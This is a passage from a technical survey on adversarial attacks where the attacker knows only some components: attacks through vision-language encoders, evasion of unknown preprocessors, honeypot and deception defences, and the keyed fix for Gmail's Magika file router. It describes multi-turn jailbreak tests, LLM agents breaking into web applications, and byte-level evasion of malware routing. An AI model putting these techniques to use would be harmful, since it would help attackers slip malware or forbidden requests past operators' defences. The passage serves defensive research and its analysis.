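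Mei and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect changes in the encoder's features to reach the language model. If the connector is a linear layer, it multiplies the features by a matrix W. The matrix stretches or shrinks changes by different factors in different directions, and the smallest factor is its smallest singular value, σ_min. So

size of the change after the layer ≥ σ_min × size of the change before it

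For example, suppose a layer doubles one feature and multiplies another by 0.6. A change of size 1 in any direction then comes out with a size of at least 0.6. Mei and colleagues report a σ_min of about 0.597 for the smaller LLaVA model, so any change would keep at least about three fifths of its size.

The bound is trivial if σ_min is zero, because any change is at least zero. This happens if changing the layer's input in some direction has no effect on its output, which is unavoidable when the layer outputs fewer numbers than it receives. For LLaVA's connector, σ_min need not be zero, because the connector turns 1,024 numbers for each image patch into 4,096. The bound is also useless if the attack can't change the encoder's features.

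More seriously, the proof doesn't cover the models in the experiment. The original LLaVA had a linear connector, as *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes, but *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) replaced it with two layers in LLaVA-1.5. According to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), between these layers is a function called GELU. It brings most negative numbers close to zero, so a large change in its input can almost vanish. Inputs of −5 and −3, for instance, give outputs less than 0.005 apart. OpenFlamingo uses a different kind of connector. Even where the bound holds, it guarantees only that the language model receives different features, not that it gives a different answer. The measured falls in scores are much better evidence than the proof.

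### An unknown preprocessor

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, studied how not knowing one component hinders an attacker. Their attacker can query an image classifier but sees only the labels. The target crops, resizes or compresses each image before classification, in a way the attacker doesn't know.

They measured how much an attack had to change an image before the classifier gave a wrong label, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The results for the strongest attack tested were as follows:

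| Preprocessor | Attacker doesn't know it | Attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels wide | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, keeping single pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, blending nearby pixels | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| JPEG compression | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

The claim that a preprocessor makes attacks up to seven times less effective refers to the size of the change an attack must make to an image. In one comparison, this rose from 3.7 to 28.5, slightly more than the largest rise in the table. The claim doesn't mean that the success rate fell to a seventh or that the attack needed seven times as many queries. The practical importance of the increase depends on how much the attacker can change an image before someone notices. An attacker limited to a change of 10 would usually succeed against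 the blending preprocessor if they knew about it, and usually fail if they didn't.

The third row shows where the loss comes from. When the target shrinks an image from 1,024 pixels wide to 224 by keeping single pixels, it discards 95% of them. An uninformed attack spreads its changes over all the pixels, so most of the changes have no effect. The measure of change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so spreading equal changes over the whole image raises it by a factor of 1,024 ÷ 224, or about 4.6. Multiplying 3.6 by this factor gives 16.5, the measured figure. In tests with another attack, improvement levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the uninformed attacker never caught up with the informed one.

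By learning the preprocessor, the attacker recovered all the loss for cropping, nearly all for the first kind of resizing and 89% for the second, but only 43% for the neural compressor. JPEG compression made the target easier to attack once the attacker knew about it, because the attack then needed a smaller change than against the classifier with no preprocessor.

An attacker can also learn the preprocessor through queries, by working through a list of possibilities and checking which fits the target's answers. Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on models hosted by Hugging Face, a company that publishes many models' settings, which allowed them to check the results:

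| What the attacker must identify | Average number of queries |
|---|---|
| Resizing, from a list of common settings | 49 |
| Cropping, any amount | 52 |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 to 100 | 70 |
| Resizing, any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 |

The attacker makes these queries only once and can then use the answer for any number of images. Knowing what developers usually do reduces the number of queries from 632 to 49, which is another example of how an attacker can infer a component from common practice. The method works only if the true preprocessor is on the list.

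### When one component is enough

In the two-component illustration, an attacker who learned one setting could recover all of the loss or none of it. The experiments suggest three conditions under which knowing one component is enough.

An attack prepared on one known component depends on the target using the same component, or a version similar enough for the attack to transfer. Mei and colleagues tested this with FARE and TeCoA, two public, adversarially trained versions of CLIP. An attack prepared on the original CLIP barely affected a LLaVA model that used FARE, whose captioning score fell from 102.4 to 100.4. An attack prepared on FARE itself cut the score to 48.6, and one prepared on TeCoA cut it further, to 25.1. An operator can therefore defeat an attack on a public encoder by retraining the encoder, but keeping the new version secret may not help if the attacker has a good substitute.

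A public model can be a useful substitute even when the target has no known connection with it. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, used CLIP to attack classifiers without querying them or seeing their training data, though the attacker knew the list of possible labels. The attack made ImageNet classifiers give a chosen wrong label up to 85% of the time. In that best case, learning more about the target could have added at most 15 percentage points. The same approach might do far worse against other targets, as the attacks on DINOv2 did.

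Secondly, everything that determines the answer has to pass through the component. In a vision-language model, the question reaches the language model without going through the vision encoder. Mei and colleagues found that the language model paid more attention to the user's text, and slightly less to the image, when answering VQAv2 questions than when writing captions. This may explain why the encoder-only attack did less damage on VQAv2, where a model can sometimes get the answer from the question alone, than on captioning, which requires the image.

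The third condition is that later components don't correct the error. Changing the number of layers in the detectors' heads made almost no difference, because those layers only interpret the features they receive. When Mei and colleagues extended their attack to the language model, the COCO score was 7.3 instead of 7.1, and the attack took almost four times as long. But none of these targets had a separate filter that examined the original image or could overrule the answer, so the experiments don't show how well an attacker who knows one component would do against a system with independent checks.

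An unknown component that comes before the known one can also weaken an attack, because it changes the known component's input. Musso and colleagues hid the detector's head and training from the attacker, but didn't test an unknown preprocessor in front of the backbone. Sitawarin and colleagues' results suggest that such a preprocessor could greatly hinder an attacker who can't send queries, but that an attacker who can send about 50 could often identify a common preprocessor before attacking.

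## Defences that feed the attacker false information

An attacker who identifies a component by querying the target relies on genuine responses, so a defender can mislead the attacker by supplying false ones. In *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception*, Zhu, Anwar and colleagues (2021) describe the aim as manipulating attackers' beliefs so that they make worse decisions. A familiar tool is the honeypot, a decoy system that does no real work and records what intruders do to it.

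Deception can work better than secrecy, because an attacker who is confident but wrong about which filter is in use does worse than one who is unsure. However, attackers have little reason to believe what a defender chooses to show them.

### Signalling games

In a signalling game, one player knows a fact and sends a signal about it. The other player sees the signal but not the fact, revises their beliefs and acts. *Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) models a network of real systems and honeypots as a signalling game. The defender labels each system "real" or "honeypot", truthfully or not, and the attacker then attacks it or withdraws.

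An equilibrium of this game must meet three conditions. The defender must choose the best label for each kind of system, given how the attacker reacts to labels. The attacker must choose the best reaction to each label, given the attacker's beliefs. Those beliefs must follow from the defender's strategy by Bayes' rule, except after a label the defender never uses, when any belief is allowed.

In a separating equilibrium, the defender sends a different signal for each kind of system, so the attacker can tell which kind it faces. The attacker learns nothing from the signal in a pooling equilibrium, because the defender sends the same one for both kinds.

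Suppose an attacker gains 4 by attacking a real system, loses 6 by attacking a honeypot, which exposes their methods, and neither gains nor loses by withdrawing. If q is the probability that a system is real, the attacker does better on average by attacking than by withdrawing when 4q > 6(1 − q), or when q is above 60%.

If 70% of systems are real and the labels are honest, the attacker attacks only real systems and averages 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 per system. But the defender would then gain by labelling real systems as honeypots, and attackers would stop trusting the labels. Pawlick and Zhu prove that, for this reason, their game has no separating equilibrium. In the pooling equilibrium, the attacker ignores the labels, attacks everything and averages 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1. If only half the systems were real, attacking everything would average −1, so the attacker would withdraw from all of them.

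In equilibrium, then, the false labels don't deceive the attacker. They protect real systems by making them indistinguishable from honeypots, and only if there are enough honeypots. With these payoffs, an attacker attacks every system when 39% are honeypots and none when 41% are. In Pawlick and Zhu's own example, the defender's payoff also rises sharply between 40% and 41%.

*A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) covers work by Carroll and Grosu in which the defender sometimes benefits from revealing part of the truth. It also notes that costs can make separating equilibria possible, in which the attacker can infer a system's true type from what the defender shows. If disguising a system takes enough money or effort, the defender may leave it undisguised.

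The defender also can't make real systems send any signal it likes, because those systems have work to do. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a system's level of activity as the signal. In its model, real systems look busy with a fixed probability, and the defender can choose only how busy the honeypots look.

For an example, suppose that half of real systems look busy. An attacker gains 3 from a busy real system and 1 from a quiet one, but loses 3 on a busy honeypot and 2 on a quiet one. An attack on a honeypot is worth 2 to the defender if it is busy and 1 if it is quiet, and keeping it busy costs 0.5. The equilibrium then depends on the share of honeypots:

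| Share of honeypots | Attacks on busy systems | Attacks on quiet systems |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Always | Always |
| 33% to 43% | 75% of the time | Always |
| Above 43% | 25% of the time | Never |

Above 33%, the defender makes some honeypots look quiet, because attackers would otherwise avoid all busy systems. Even attackers who fully expect deception leave many real systems alone.

### Committing to a signalling rule

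The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced Bayesian persuasion in 2011. It differs from a signalling game only in that the sender commits to a signalling rule before learning the fact, and the receiver knows the rule.

Suppose there are 100 systems, 70 real and 30 honeypots, with the payoffs of the first example. Without a commitment from the defender, the attacker attacks all of them. Now suppose the defender commits to marking all 30 honeypots and 44 randomly chosen real systems as "suspect", and the other 26 as "real". A suspect system is real with probability 44 ÷ 74 ≈ 59.5%, just below the 60% at which an attack breaks even on average. The attacker therefore leaves the suspect systems alone, and the number of real systems attacked falls from 70 to 26.

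Attacking everything brings the attacker 70 × 4 − 30 × 6 = 100, and attacking only the 25 also brings 25 × 4 = 100. The defender therefore gains while the attacker loses nothing, which would be impossible in a zero-sum game. The best rule comes from the same concavification, or stretched string, as in Aumann and Maschler's theorem.

This arrangement works only if the defender can commit to it. Otherwise, once attackers trusted the marks, the defender would want to mark the other 25 real systems as suspect too. Attackers would expect this and go back to attacking everything. An operator could come close to a real commitment by having fixed software apply the marks at known rates, which attackers could check over time.

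### Useless answers from a language model

When a chatbot refuses a request, the attacker learns that the attempt failed and can try something else. If the chatbot instead gives a vague answer that might pass for a success, the attacker learns much less from the attempt.

*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence of this kind that uses four AI agents. One delays suspicious conversations and gives vague replies. Another writes replies that look like progress but contain nothing useful. A third records the attacker's techniques, and a fourth coordinates the others and adjusts their replies as the attack develops.

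They tested it with 100 prepared conversations of 3 to 10 turns, which begin innocently and build up to a forbidden request. AI judges scored each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (highly harmful). An attack succeeded if any reply scored at least 4, and a conversation counted as misleading if any reply scored exactly 2. The comparison was with four other defences. These totals come from the results for the seven types of attack, and the paper's printed averages for attack success differ somewhat:

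| Model | Successful attacks, HoneyTrap | Successful attacks, best other defence | Misleading conversations, HoneyTrap | Misleading conversations, best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6 | 9 | 53 | 16 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 8 | 59 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 | 12 | 23 | 54 | 28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 25 | 67 | 30 |

For the two OpenAI models, attack success improved by only two or three conversations, which could easily be chance. The improvement was much larger for the other two. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

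The misleading conversations are harder to interpret. A score of 2 means that a judge found a reply misleading, not that an attacker believed it, and the same conversation can also contain a harmful reply. Li and colleagues also ran what they call an adaptive test, in which single elaborate prompts succeeded between 2% and 17% of the time. The test was not adaptive in the usual sense, because the attackers did not design their prompts around the deception. An attacker who knew about the deception could check answers against another source, at least where a wrong answer is easy to recognise.

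False alarms can also do more harm when a system deceives suspected attackers than when it refuses them, because a legitimate user would notice a refusal but may rely on a plausible but useless answer.

### AI attackers among decoys

In other experiments, an AI attacks ordinary networks and web applications. These experiments provide evidence about how AI attackers handle false information, but not about how well deception protects AI systems.

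Singer, Saquib and colleagues (2025), in *Perry*, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 attack emulated company networks. It stole data in two of ten runs without decoys, and in none of the ten runs with each of three decoy strategies. This is weak evidence that decoys prevent theft, because if they made no difference, the two thefts in 40 runs would both fall among the ten without decoys about 6% of the time. Stronger evidence that decoys misled the model is that 88% to 92% of its commands went to them.

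Singer and colleagues also tested scripted attackers, and the results depended heavily on what the attacker knew. In a network modelled on the one in the 2017 Equifax breach, decoys caused a 49% delay for an attacker who had to explore, but only a 2.5% delay for one who already knew the layout, because that attacker went straight to the data. False information about the layout restored much of the protection. In a second network, it slowed a knowledgeable attacker by 54.5% on average, and by a factor of 3.2 when the defender also concentrated the decoys in the most critical area.

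Decoys alone usually delayed scripted attackers without stopping them. Defences that also restored the affected machine when an attacker touched a decoy stopped many more. A decoy can therefore be useful as an alarm even if it fools the attacker only briefly.

Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, used decoys to trigger a diversion. A language model reads a web application's code in advance and plans fake pages and credentials. When a visitor uses one of these, or attacks a place the plan lists as risky, a router sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

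The basic version of this defence cut the number of real applications that Claude Opus 4.8 broke into from 26 of 40 to five. ARTEX, an attack framework already used in real intrusions, broke into 20 of the 40 without the defence and none with it, although nine of the 40 defended tasks had no valid run. On 20 new applications, its total fell from 15 to none. Many of ARTEX's attacks still worked, but on the copy, so most of the protection came from the diversion. Roh and colleagues did not test whether blocking the same visitors would have worked as well.

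The planted secrets test more directly whether the attacker believes false information. Across 120 tasks with two versions of the defence, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine 30 times, including 20 times when none of its attacks had worked. In five of those reports, it correctly called another item a decoy. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. Both attackers had instructions to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, but they differed in model, software and how the researchers recorded their answers, so the reason for the different results is unclear.

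### When attackers expect deception

Signalling games assume that the attacker knows the defender may lie. Zhu and colleagues instead describe hypergames, in which each player has their own, possibly mistaken, picture of the game. An attacker who has never considered honeypots assumes that every system is real. In the first example, where half the systems are real, this attacker attacks everything and loses 1 per system on average, while one who expects honeypots withdraws and loses nothing.

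Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, tested how much an AI attacker gains from knowing how to recognise honeypots. Three openly available models examined networks that contained common open-source honeypots, with and without instructions on how to identify them. The models identified 19% of 1,008 honeypots without the instructions and 97% with them. False alarms on a real service fell from 4.9% to 0.7%. The models had the same evidence in both cases, but without the instructions they usually failed to recognise it as a sign of a honeypot.

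The effect on an attacker's decisions can be large. Suppose that half the systems are honeypots, with the payoffs of the first example, and that these rates apply to all of them. Without the instructions, a system that the attacker judges to be real has a 54% chance of being real. This is below the 60% threshold, so the attacker should still leave every system alone. With the instructions, the chance rises to 97%. The attacker then attacks the systems judged to be real and averages 1.9 per system, which is 95% of the 2 that an attacker would average by knowing exactly which systems are real.

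To deter the instructed attacker, the defender would need more than 22 honeypots for every real system, instead of two for every three.

In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that estimates how likely each system is to be genuine and decides for itself whether to continue. In a test with 12 real systems and eight honeypots, checking again after entry cut the average amount wasted on each honeypot from $0.50 to $0.04. With a budget of $5, the attacker broke into 3.7 real systems on average, compared with 2.3 when it chose targets at random. The test was small, and its set-up made honeypots easy to recognise after entry.

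A warning that decoys may be present has a different effect from instructions for recognising them. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study of 130 professional security testers in which those warned made less progress even when they couldn't identify the decoys. In the researchers' own experiment, a warning led models without recognition instructions to avoid 23% of the targets they had planned to attack, and models with instructions to avoid 40%. Some of the avoided targets were real. The theory predicts this if the warning raises the attacker's estimate of the share of targets that are honeypots above the threshold. But an operator without any honeypots can issue the same warning, so attackers may learn to ignore it.

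Pawlick and Zhu found that a deceptive defender's payoff can rise when attackers become able to detect deception. The first example shows one way this could happen. With 30 honeypots among 100 systems, an attacker who can't tell honeypots from real systems attacks all 70 real ones. An attacker with the uninstructed models' error rates avoids every system it flags as a honeypot, including three or four real ones.

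Defenders can also use honeypots to learn about the attacker. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, designed decoy services that require an attacking AI to write text before it can reach its goal. Using this text and any model name the attacker gave, they correctly identified the attacking model, out of 15 candidates, about 90% of the time. When they told models to give a false name, the wording of the text still helped identify them.

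The 97% result applies to widely used honeypots whose telltale signs researchers have already published. Decoys built for a single application, like those of Roh and colleagues, may not share those signs, but no one has yet tested that defence against attackers who expect it.

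## A deployed system: the file-type classifier in Gmail's malware scanning

Researchers set up most of the targets in these experiments themselves. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) instead studies a system in daily use, the part of Gmail that checks attachments for malicious software (malware). Google had published one component of this system in full and kept the rest private. The case therefore tests how much an attacker can achieve in practice by knowing a single component, and how much protection the operator regains by making that component secret again. Seven of the ten authors had also written the paper that introduced the component, so this is largely a test by the system's own developers.

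### How Gmail sorts attachments

Many malware scanners specialise in one type of file, such as PDFs or Office documents, and running all of them on every attachment would take too much computing power. Gmail therefore has to identify each attachment's type before choosing a scanner. The file's name is poor evidence of its type because anyone can change it.

Gmail identifies file types with Magika, a small neural network that reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file. The version that Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Magika* chose among 113 file types, or gave a generic label if its confidence was low. In tests on 1.2 million files, they measured an average F1 score of 99%. The F1 score combines how often a model's labels are right with how many files of each type it finds. They estimate that Magika sends Office scanners several million files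 a day that older methods would not have sent there, so an operator who removed it would lose protection.

In February 2024 Google released the code and trained model. The announcement, Google's *Magika* (2024), also disclosed that Gmail, Google Drive and Safe Browsing used the system to route hundreds of billions of files a week to the right scanners. Anyone could now have white-box knowledge of the router while knowing nothing about the scanners behind it.

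An attacker may only need to make the router mislabel a file. If the router labels a malicious PDF as something else, the PDF scanner never examines it, however good that scanner is. Fratantonio and colleagues had warned that attackers might use the published model to find small changes that produce a wrong label, though they thought it might be hard to make such changes automatically without breaking the file.

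### With the exact model

Nasr and colleagues tested attacks on Magika using 1,130 files, ten of each type. An attack succeeded if Magika gave the altered file a wrong type, and they measured the size of the attack by the number of bytes changed. An attacker with the exact model could mislead Magika about 90% of the time by changing five bytes. Those five bytes are about 0.3% of the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads, though they are a negligible part of a file of several megabytes.

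Some of those changes would have left the file unusable, so Nasr and colleagues repeated the attack on seven common formats, allowing only changes that kept the file valid. The attacker then had to change 13 bytes to reach 90% success, and with more changes the attack worked on every file. These results come from about 70 files, ten per type.

The 90% figures are misclassification rates, not the share of malware that could have passed through Gmail. Most of the test files were probably harmless, because Fratantonio and colleagues had excluded any file from the malware-scanning service VirusTotal that an antivirus program flagged.

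Nasr and colleagues tested whether a wrong label could let malware through by sending an altered malicious PDF between two of their own accounts, with the Gmail team's permission. Gmail delivered it. This is strong evidence that the weakness was real, but the test used only one file, which popular antivirus programs already failed to recognise. The researchers also had to avoid Gmail rules that don't depend on Magika, and doing so could stop the file from opening normally on some recipients' computers. They don't report what happened to the same file without the changes aimed at Magika, so it is unclear how much of the success came from misrouting.

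Unlike the targets in the laboratory studies, which were single known components, Gmail had separate checks that the attacker could not get past by knowing Magika alone. But the attacker needed only a rough idea of how these checks worked, and no knowledge of the specialised scanners.

### Taking the exact model away

The obvious remedy is to run a private model that differs from the public one. Nasr and colleagues tried several versions of this. In each, the attacker knew the architecture and the training method and had similar training data, but lacked the parameters of the model in use. The results form a ladder of knowledge:

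| What the attacker has | Bytes changed | Files misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model, and the file need not still work | 5 | 90% |
| The exact model, and the file must still work | 13 | 90% |
| One surrogate trained from a different random seed | 10 | 35% |
| Many such surrogates | – | Close to the rate with the exact model |
| Many surrogates, against a target that reads from hidden positions | – | Above 90% |
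| 512 surrogates, against a target with a secret key | 50 | About 20% |

A random seed sets the starting point of training and the order of the examples. Two models that differ only in their seeds end up with different parameters but do the same job about equally well. An attacker who has the exact model and changes ten bytes succeeds at least 90% of the time. If the attacker has only one surrogate trained with a different seed, the success rate is at least 55 percentage points lower.

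This loss nearly disappears if the attacker trains more surrogates and looks for changes that mislead all of them at once. A change that works on many surrogates is less likely to depend on an accident of one model's training and more likely to depend on something that all models of this kind share, including the target. The large advantage that knowing the exact parameters gives over using a single surrogate therefore shrinks to very little when the attacker can train hundreds.

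Training hundreds of surrogates takes a lot of computing time but is feasible. Fratantonio and colleagues took six days and 21 hours to train Magika on a machine with one consumer graphics card, so 512 full training runs would take one such machine almost ten years, or 512 machines about a week. Surrogates trained for less time might do nearly as well, because the full run passed through the training data 30 times and the model was already very accurate after the first few passes. At one pass each, or about five and a half hours, 512 surrogates would take one machine about four months.

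Changing the private model's architecture gave somewhat more protection than changing its seed. Attackers regained some of their lost effectiveness by training surrogates with a variety of architectures, but Nasr and colleagues found that this did not guarantee success against a defender with plenty of computing power.

They also changed the positions of the bytes the private model reads and kept the new positions secret. The model still read 1,536 bytes from three parts of the file. The change greatly reduced the success of an attack prepared on a single surrogate. Attackers then trained up to 4,096 surrogates with randomly chosen positions, and their success rate rose above 90%. Attackers who first narrowed down the positions by querying the target needed less computing power, but still more than against a target that differed only in its seed.

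Another defence instead fine-tunes the public model before release so that it stays accurate but responds to small changes in the input differently from the private model. An attack prepared on the public model then tends to fail against the private one. In the test, attackers knew about the defence and trained surrogates with the same procedure, and the defence helped less the more they trained.

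Adversarial training, which makes the model harder to fool instead of relying on a secret, reduced accuracy on ordinary files. Accuracy fell from 99% to 97% for a model trained to withstand changes of up to ten bytes, and to less than 90% for one trained for 15 bytes. Even a two-point loss means a huge number of mistakes for a service that handles billions of files. Attackers who changed more bytes than the model was trained to withstand still succeeded almost every time.

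### A key in the preprocessing

Nasr and colleagues then added a secret key, following Kerckhoffs's principle that everything else about a defence may be public. Earlier papers had tried this for classifiers, including *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018). The Gmail version borrows from the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher that scrambles data in blocks of 16 bytes. AES repeats the same operations in several rounds, and the result depends on the key.

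The defence divides the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks and scrambles each with one round of AES before the classifier reads them. The classifier is trained on files scrambled with the same key, so it never needs the original bytes. Full AES would destroy nearly every pattern a classifier could use. One round leaves some intact, and identical blocks stay identical because each is scrambled separately. Accuracy fell greatly in a variant where each block also affected the next.

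The attacker in the test knew the whole procedure except the key and the random choices made in training. They trained 512 surrogate models, each with its own key and seed, and looked for changes that misled all of them. Even when they changed 50 bytes, only about 20% of these attacks worked on the target. Some of the successes may not have depended on the surrogates, because changing many bytes at random also causes mistakes. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an attacker gains no advantage from having the public version of the model.

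Nasr and colleagues report that one round has little effect on accuracy, but more rounds reduce it significantly. The extra processing takes less than a millionth of a second per file, compared with about six thousandths of a second for Magika itself. Google deployed the defence in Gmail, and the researchers say the attacks in their study no longer work there. They released the code for the defence but not for the attacks.

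### Why this secret held

Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of possible settings. There are a limited number of sensible ways to prepare a file for a classifier, so an attacker who tries enough of them will come close to the right one. A key creates far too many possibilities for an attacker to do this.

A simple calculation illustrates the point. Let s be the share of possible targets that a randomly chosen surrogate resembles closely enough to be useful. The probability that none of N surrogates is close enough is

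(1 − s)^N

If s is 1%, an attacker with 512 surrogates has a 0.6% chance of missing. If s is one in a million, that chance rises to 99.95%, and an attacker with a million surrogates would still miss 37% of the time.

The attack's success depends on s, and a long list of possible settings doesn't always make s small. If each of the three reading positions could shift by up to 200 bytes in either direction, there would be about 64 million combinations, far more than 4,096 surrogates could cover one by one. But a surrogate that starts reading ten bytes too early reads almost the same data as the target, so each surrogate covers many neighbouring settings. The shortest AES key has 128 bits, so there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. Even keys that are mostly right make up such a tiny share that no attacker would hit one by chance.

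This explanation resembles Głuch and Urbanke's bound on queries, which also depends on the share of possible models that one attack can cover. But it leaves out that a surrogate can help the attacker without closely resembling the target, if all the models in a class share weaknesses. Scrambling presumably reduces these shared weaknesses too, because two models with different keys receive very different inputs from the same file. The experiment doesn't show how much of the protection comes from this effect and how much from the number of possible keys. A test with the same scrambling but only a dozen possible keys would help separate the two.

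Having many possible keys also doesn't guarantee security if an attacker can tell when a guess is getting closer. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps* (2021) used secret keys to make an image classifier useless to anyone who stole it. The thief can adjust a guessed key piece by piece and keep the changes that improve accuracy. When the key was applied in one part of the network, this attack found a substitute key that gave 89% accuracy. In other parts with fewer possible keys, the same attack reached only 16% to 24%.

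### What could still defeat it

The defence fails if the key leaks, because the attacker then has full knowledge of the system again. In some designs, a leaked key makes the system less secure than it would be without one. *Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) studied a network intrusion detector that used a secret mask to vary how it processed traffic, and found that an attacker who knew the mask could evade this detector more easily than a version without a mask.

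The operator can replace a key but has to retrain the model each time. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) notes the same requirement for a similar defence for images. Retraining Magika takes about a week on one machine, which would be a small expense for Google. The change would not affect an attacker who had trained 512 surrogates for random keys, but one who had stolen the key or learned about the target through queries would have to start again.

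Queries are probably the more serious threat. Nasr and colleagues found that attacking the keyed model directly worked better than transfer, and they accept that a large enough search could defeat the defence. Their tests don't include an attempt to recover the key. *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (2015) found that an attacker who received feedback on test inputs could recover the key of that earlier detector with few queries. One round of AES would also be easy to break if an attacker could see the scrambled bytes. Gmail doesn't show them, and a sender learns little more than whether a message arrived, so recovering the key should be harder than in either of those cases, though how much harder is an open question.

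An image classifier with a built-in key shows the difference between transfer and queries more clearly. *Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019) gave each network its own key to prevent an attacker from buying a cheap home camera, working out how to fool it and using the result on a bank's camera with the same software. In one test on small photographs, an attack cut accuracy to 7% on the network it was prepared on, but only to 61% on a network with a different key. An attacker who had no access to the first network's parameters but could query it freely cut its accuracy to 8%. The key limited how much an attacker could learn about one network from another, but gave almost no protection to a network the attacker could query.

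Different keys didn't always block transfer either. Under a stronger attack, the second network's accuracy was 21% with different keys and 15% in a comparable test without keys. The defence's detector flagged 95.5% of these altered images, so most of the protection in that test came from detection.

The remaining weakness of the Gmail defence is the number of bytes an attacker might change. Testing it against 50 changed bytes was demanding, given that five or 13 were enough before, but an attacker has no particular reason to stop at 50. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the count doesn't fully capture an attacker's effort. Someone who can alter thousands of bytes without breaking the file may find it no harder to change 500 than 50.

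### The case as a game

Before the fix, Google had in effect committed to one option and published it. With the keyed defence, Google publishes the rules and keeps only the randomly drawn key secret.

The defender didn't know which type of attacker to expect. Suppose one attacker in five can train hundreds of surrogates and succeeds 90% of the time against a model with a new seed, while the rest can train only one and succeed 35% of the time. The overall success rate is then 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 35 = 46%. If only one attacker in 50 could train hundreds, the rate would be 36%, and a new seed might look like a reasonable defence. With the key, the defender doesn't have to estimate these shares, because even the attacker with 512 surrogates does badly against it.

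How much an operator loses by disclosing something depends on what it discloses. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, examined a much smaller disclosure than Google's, which was only whether an image classifier had any defence against altered inputs. They tested nine transfer attacks on 181 models and found that attacks usually worked better when the surrogate matched the target, defended or not. For one attack on ImageNet classifiers, the share of images that the target got wrong was as follows:

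| | Target undefended | Target defended |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate undefended | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Surrogate defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

A defender who must choose one kind of target and reveal the choice does best with a defended model, which has an error rate of 36.4%. If the choice stays secret, the defender can use an undefended model 21.5% of the time, which lowers the rate to 36.1%. Across 18 combinations of attack and dataset, disclosure made no difference in seven and raised the error rate by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points in the others. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security, but the effect they measured is much smaller than the loss of at least 55 points for Gmail's attackers when they had one surrogate instead of the exact model. Their transparent defender also has to reveal the actual choice, whereas announcing only the 21.5% probability would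 not raise the error rate, by von Neumann's theorem.

In the same data, assuming the wrong kind of target can make an attack much weaker. Against defended classifiers of small images, the best attack using an undefended surrogate added 4.6 percentage points to the error rate, while the best using a defended surrogate added 17.2. Learning that the target is defended would therefore help an attacker a lot if they had never considered that possibility, but hardly at all if they had already prepared for it.

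For Gmail, the payoff that matters is how often malware reaches someone, and no one has published the figures needed to calculate it. Suppose the right scanner misses 5% of malicious files and the wrong one misses 60%. If an attacker misleads the router 90% of the time, 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 5 = 54.5% of malicious files get through, compared with 16% if the attacker misleads it 20% of the time. But if the wrong scanner missed only 10%, the two figures would be 9.5% and 6%, and protecting the router would matter much less. How much an attacker gains from knowing Magika therefore depends on the scanners, which the attacker knows nothing about.

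### How far the case generalises

Like Gmail's scanner, another scanning platform chooses its detection engines by file type, and a wrong type can let a malicious file through, according to slides from the security conference hack.lu (2025). Other systems may have the same weakness if a public model decides what a private component examines. How serious it is depends on what else checks the input.

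The defence may be harder to apply to other tasks. Nasr and colleagues suspect that it works because file types differ so much that a classifier can still tell them apart after scrambling. Recognising a face or judging the meaning of a sentence depends on subtler patterns, which scrambling might destroy. Researchers would have to test each task separately to see whether a key can protect the model without ruining its accuracy.

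The measurements also come from only one version of one model. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) introduced a public model that recognises more than 200 file types, about twice as many as the version in the study. A model that distinguishes more types might be easier to mislead, but an attacker would gain little by getting one kind of program code classified as another if both went to the same scanner.

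## Surveys and incident records: what real attackers know

In these games and experiments, the researcher decides what the attacker knows. To find out which assumptions are realistic, researchers have asked people who build AI systems what outsiders can access and have looked for traces of real attacks. The results suggest that most attackers know little about the models they attack, though neither method measures an attacker's knowledge directly.

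### What outsiders can access

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. The survey was anonymous, ran from April to July 2023 and asked each person about one project. About half of the respondents had models in production, and three quarters worked for companies based in North America or Europe. They reported what third parties could access:

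| | Open to third parties | Not accessible |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| The training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| Queries to the model | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| The model's outputs | 49.1% | 37.0% |

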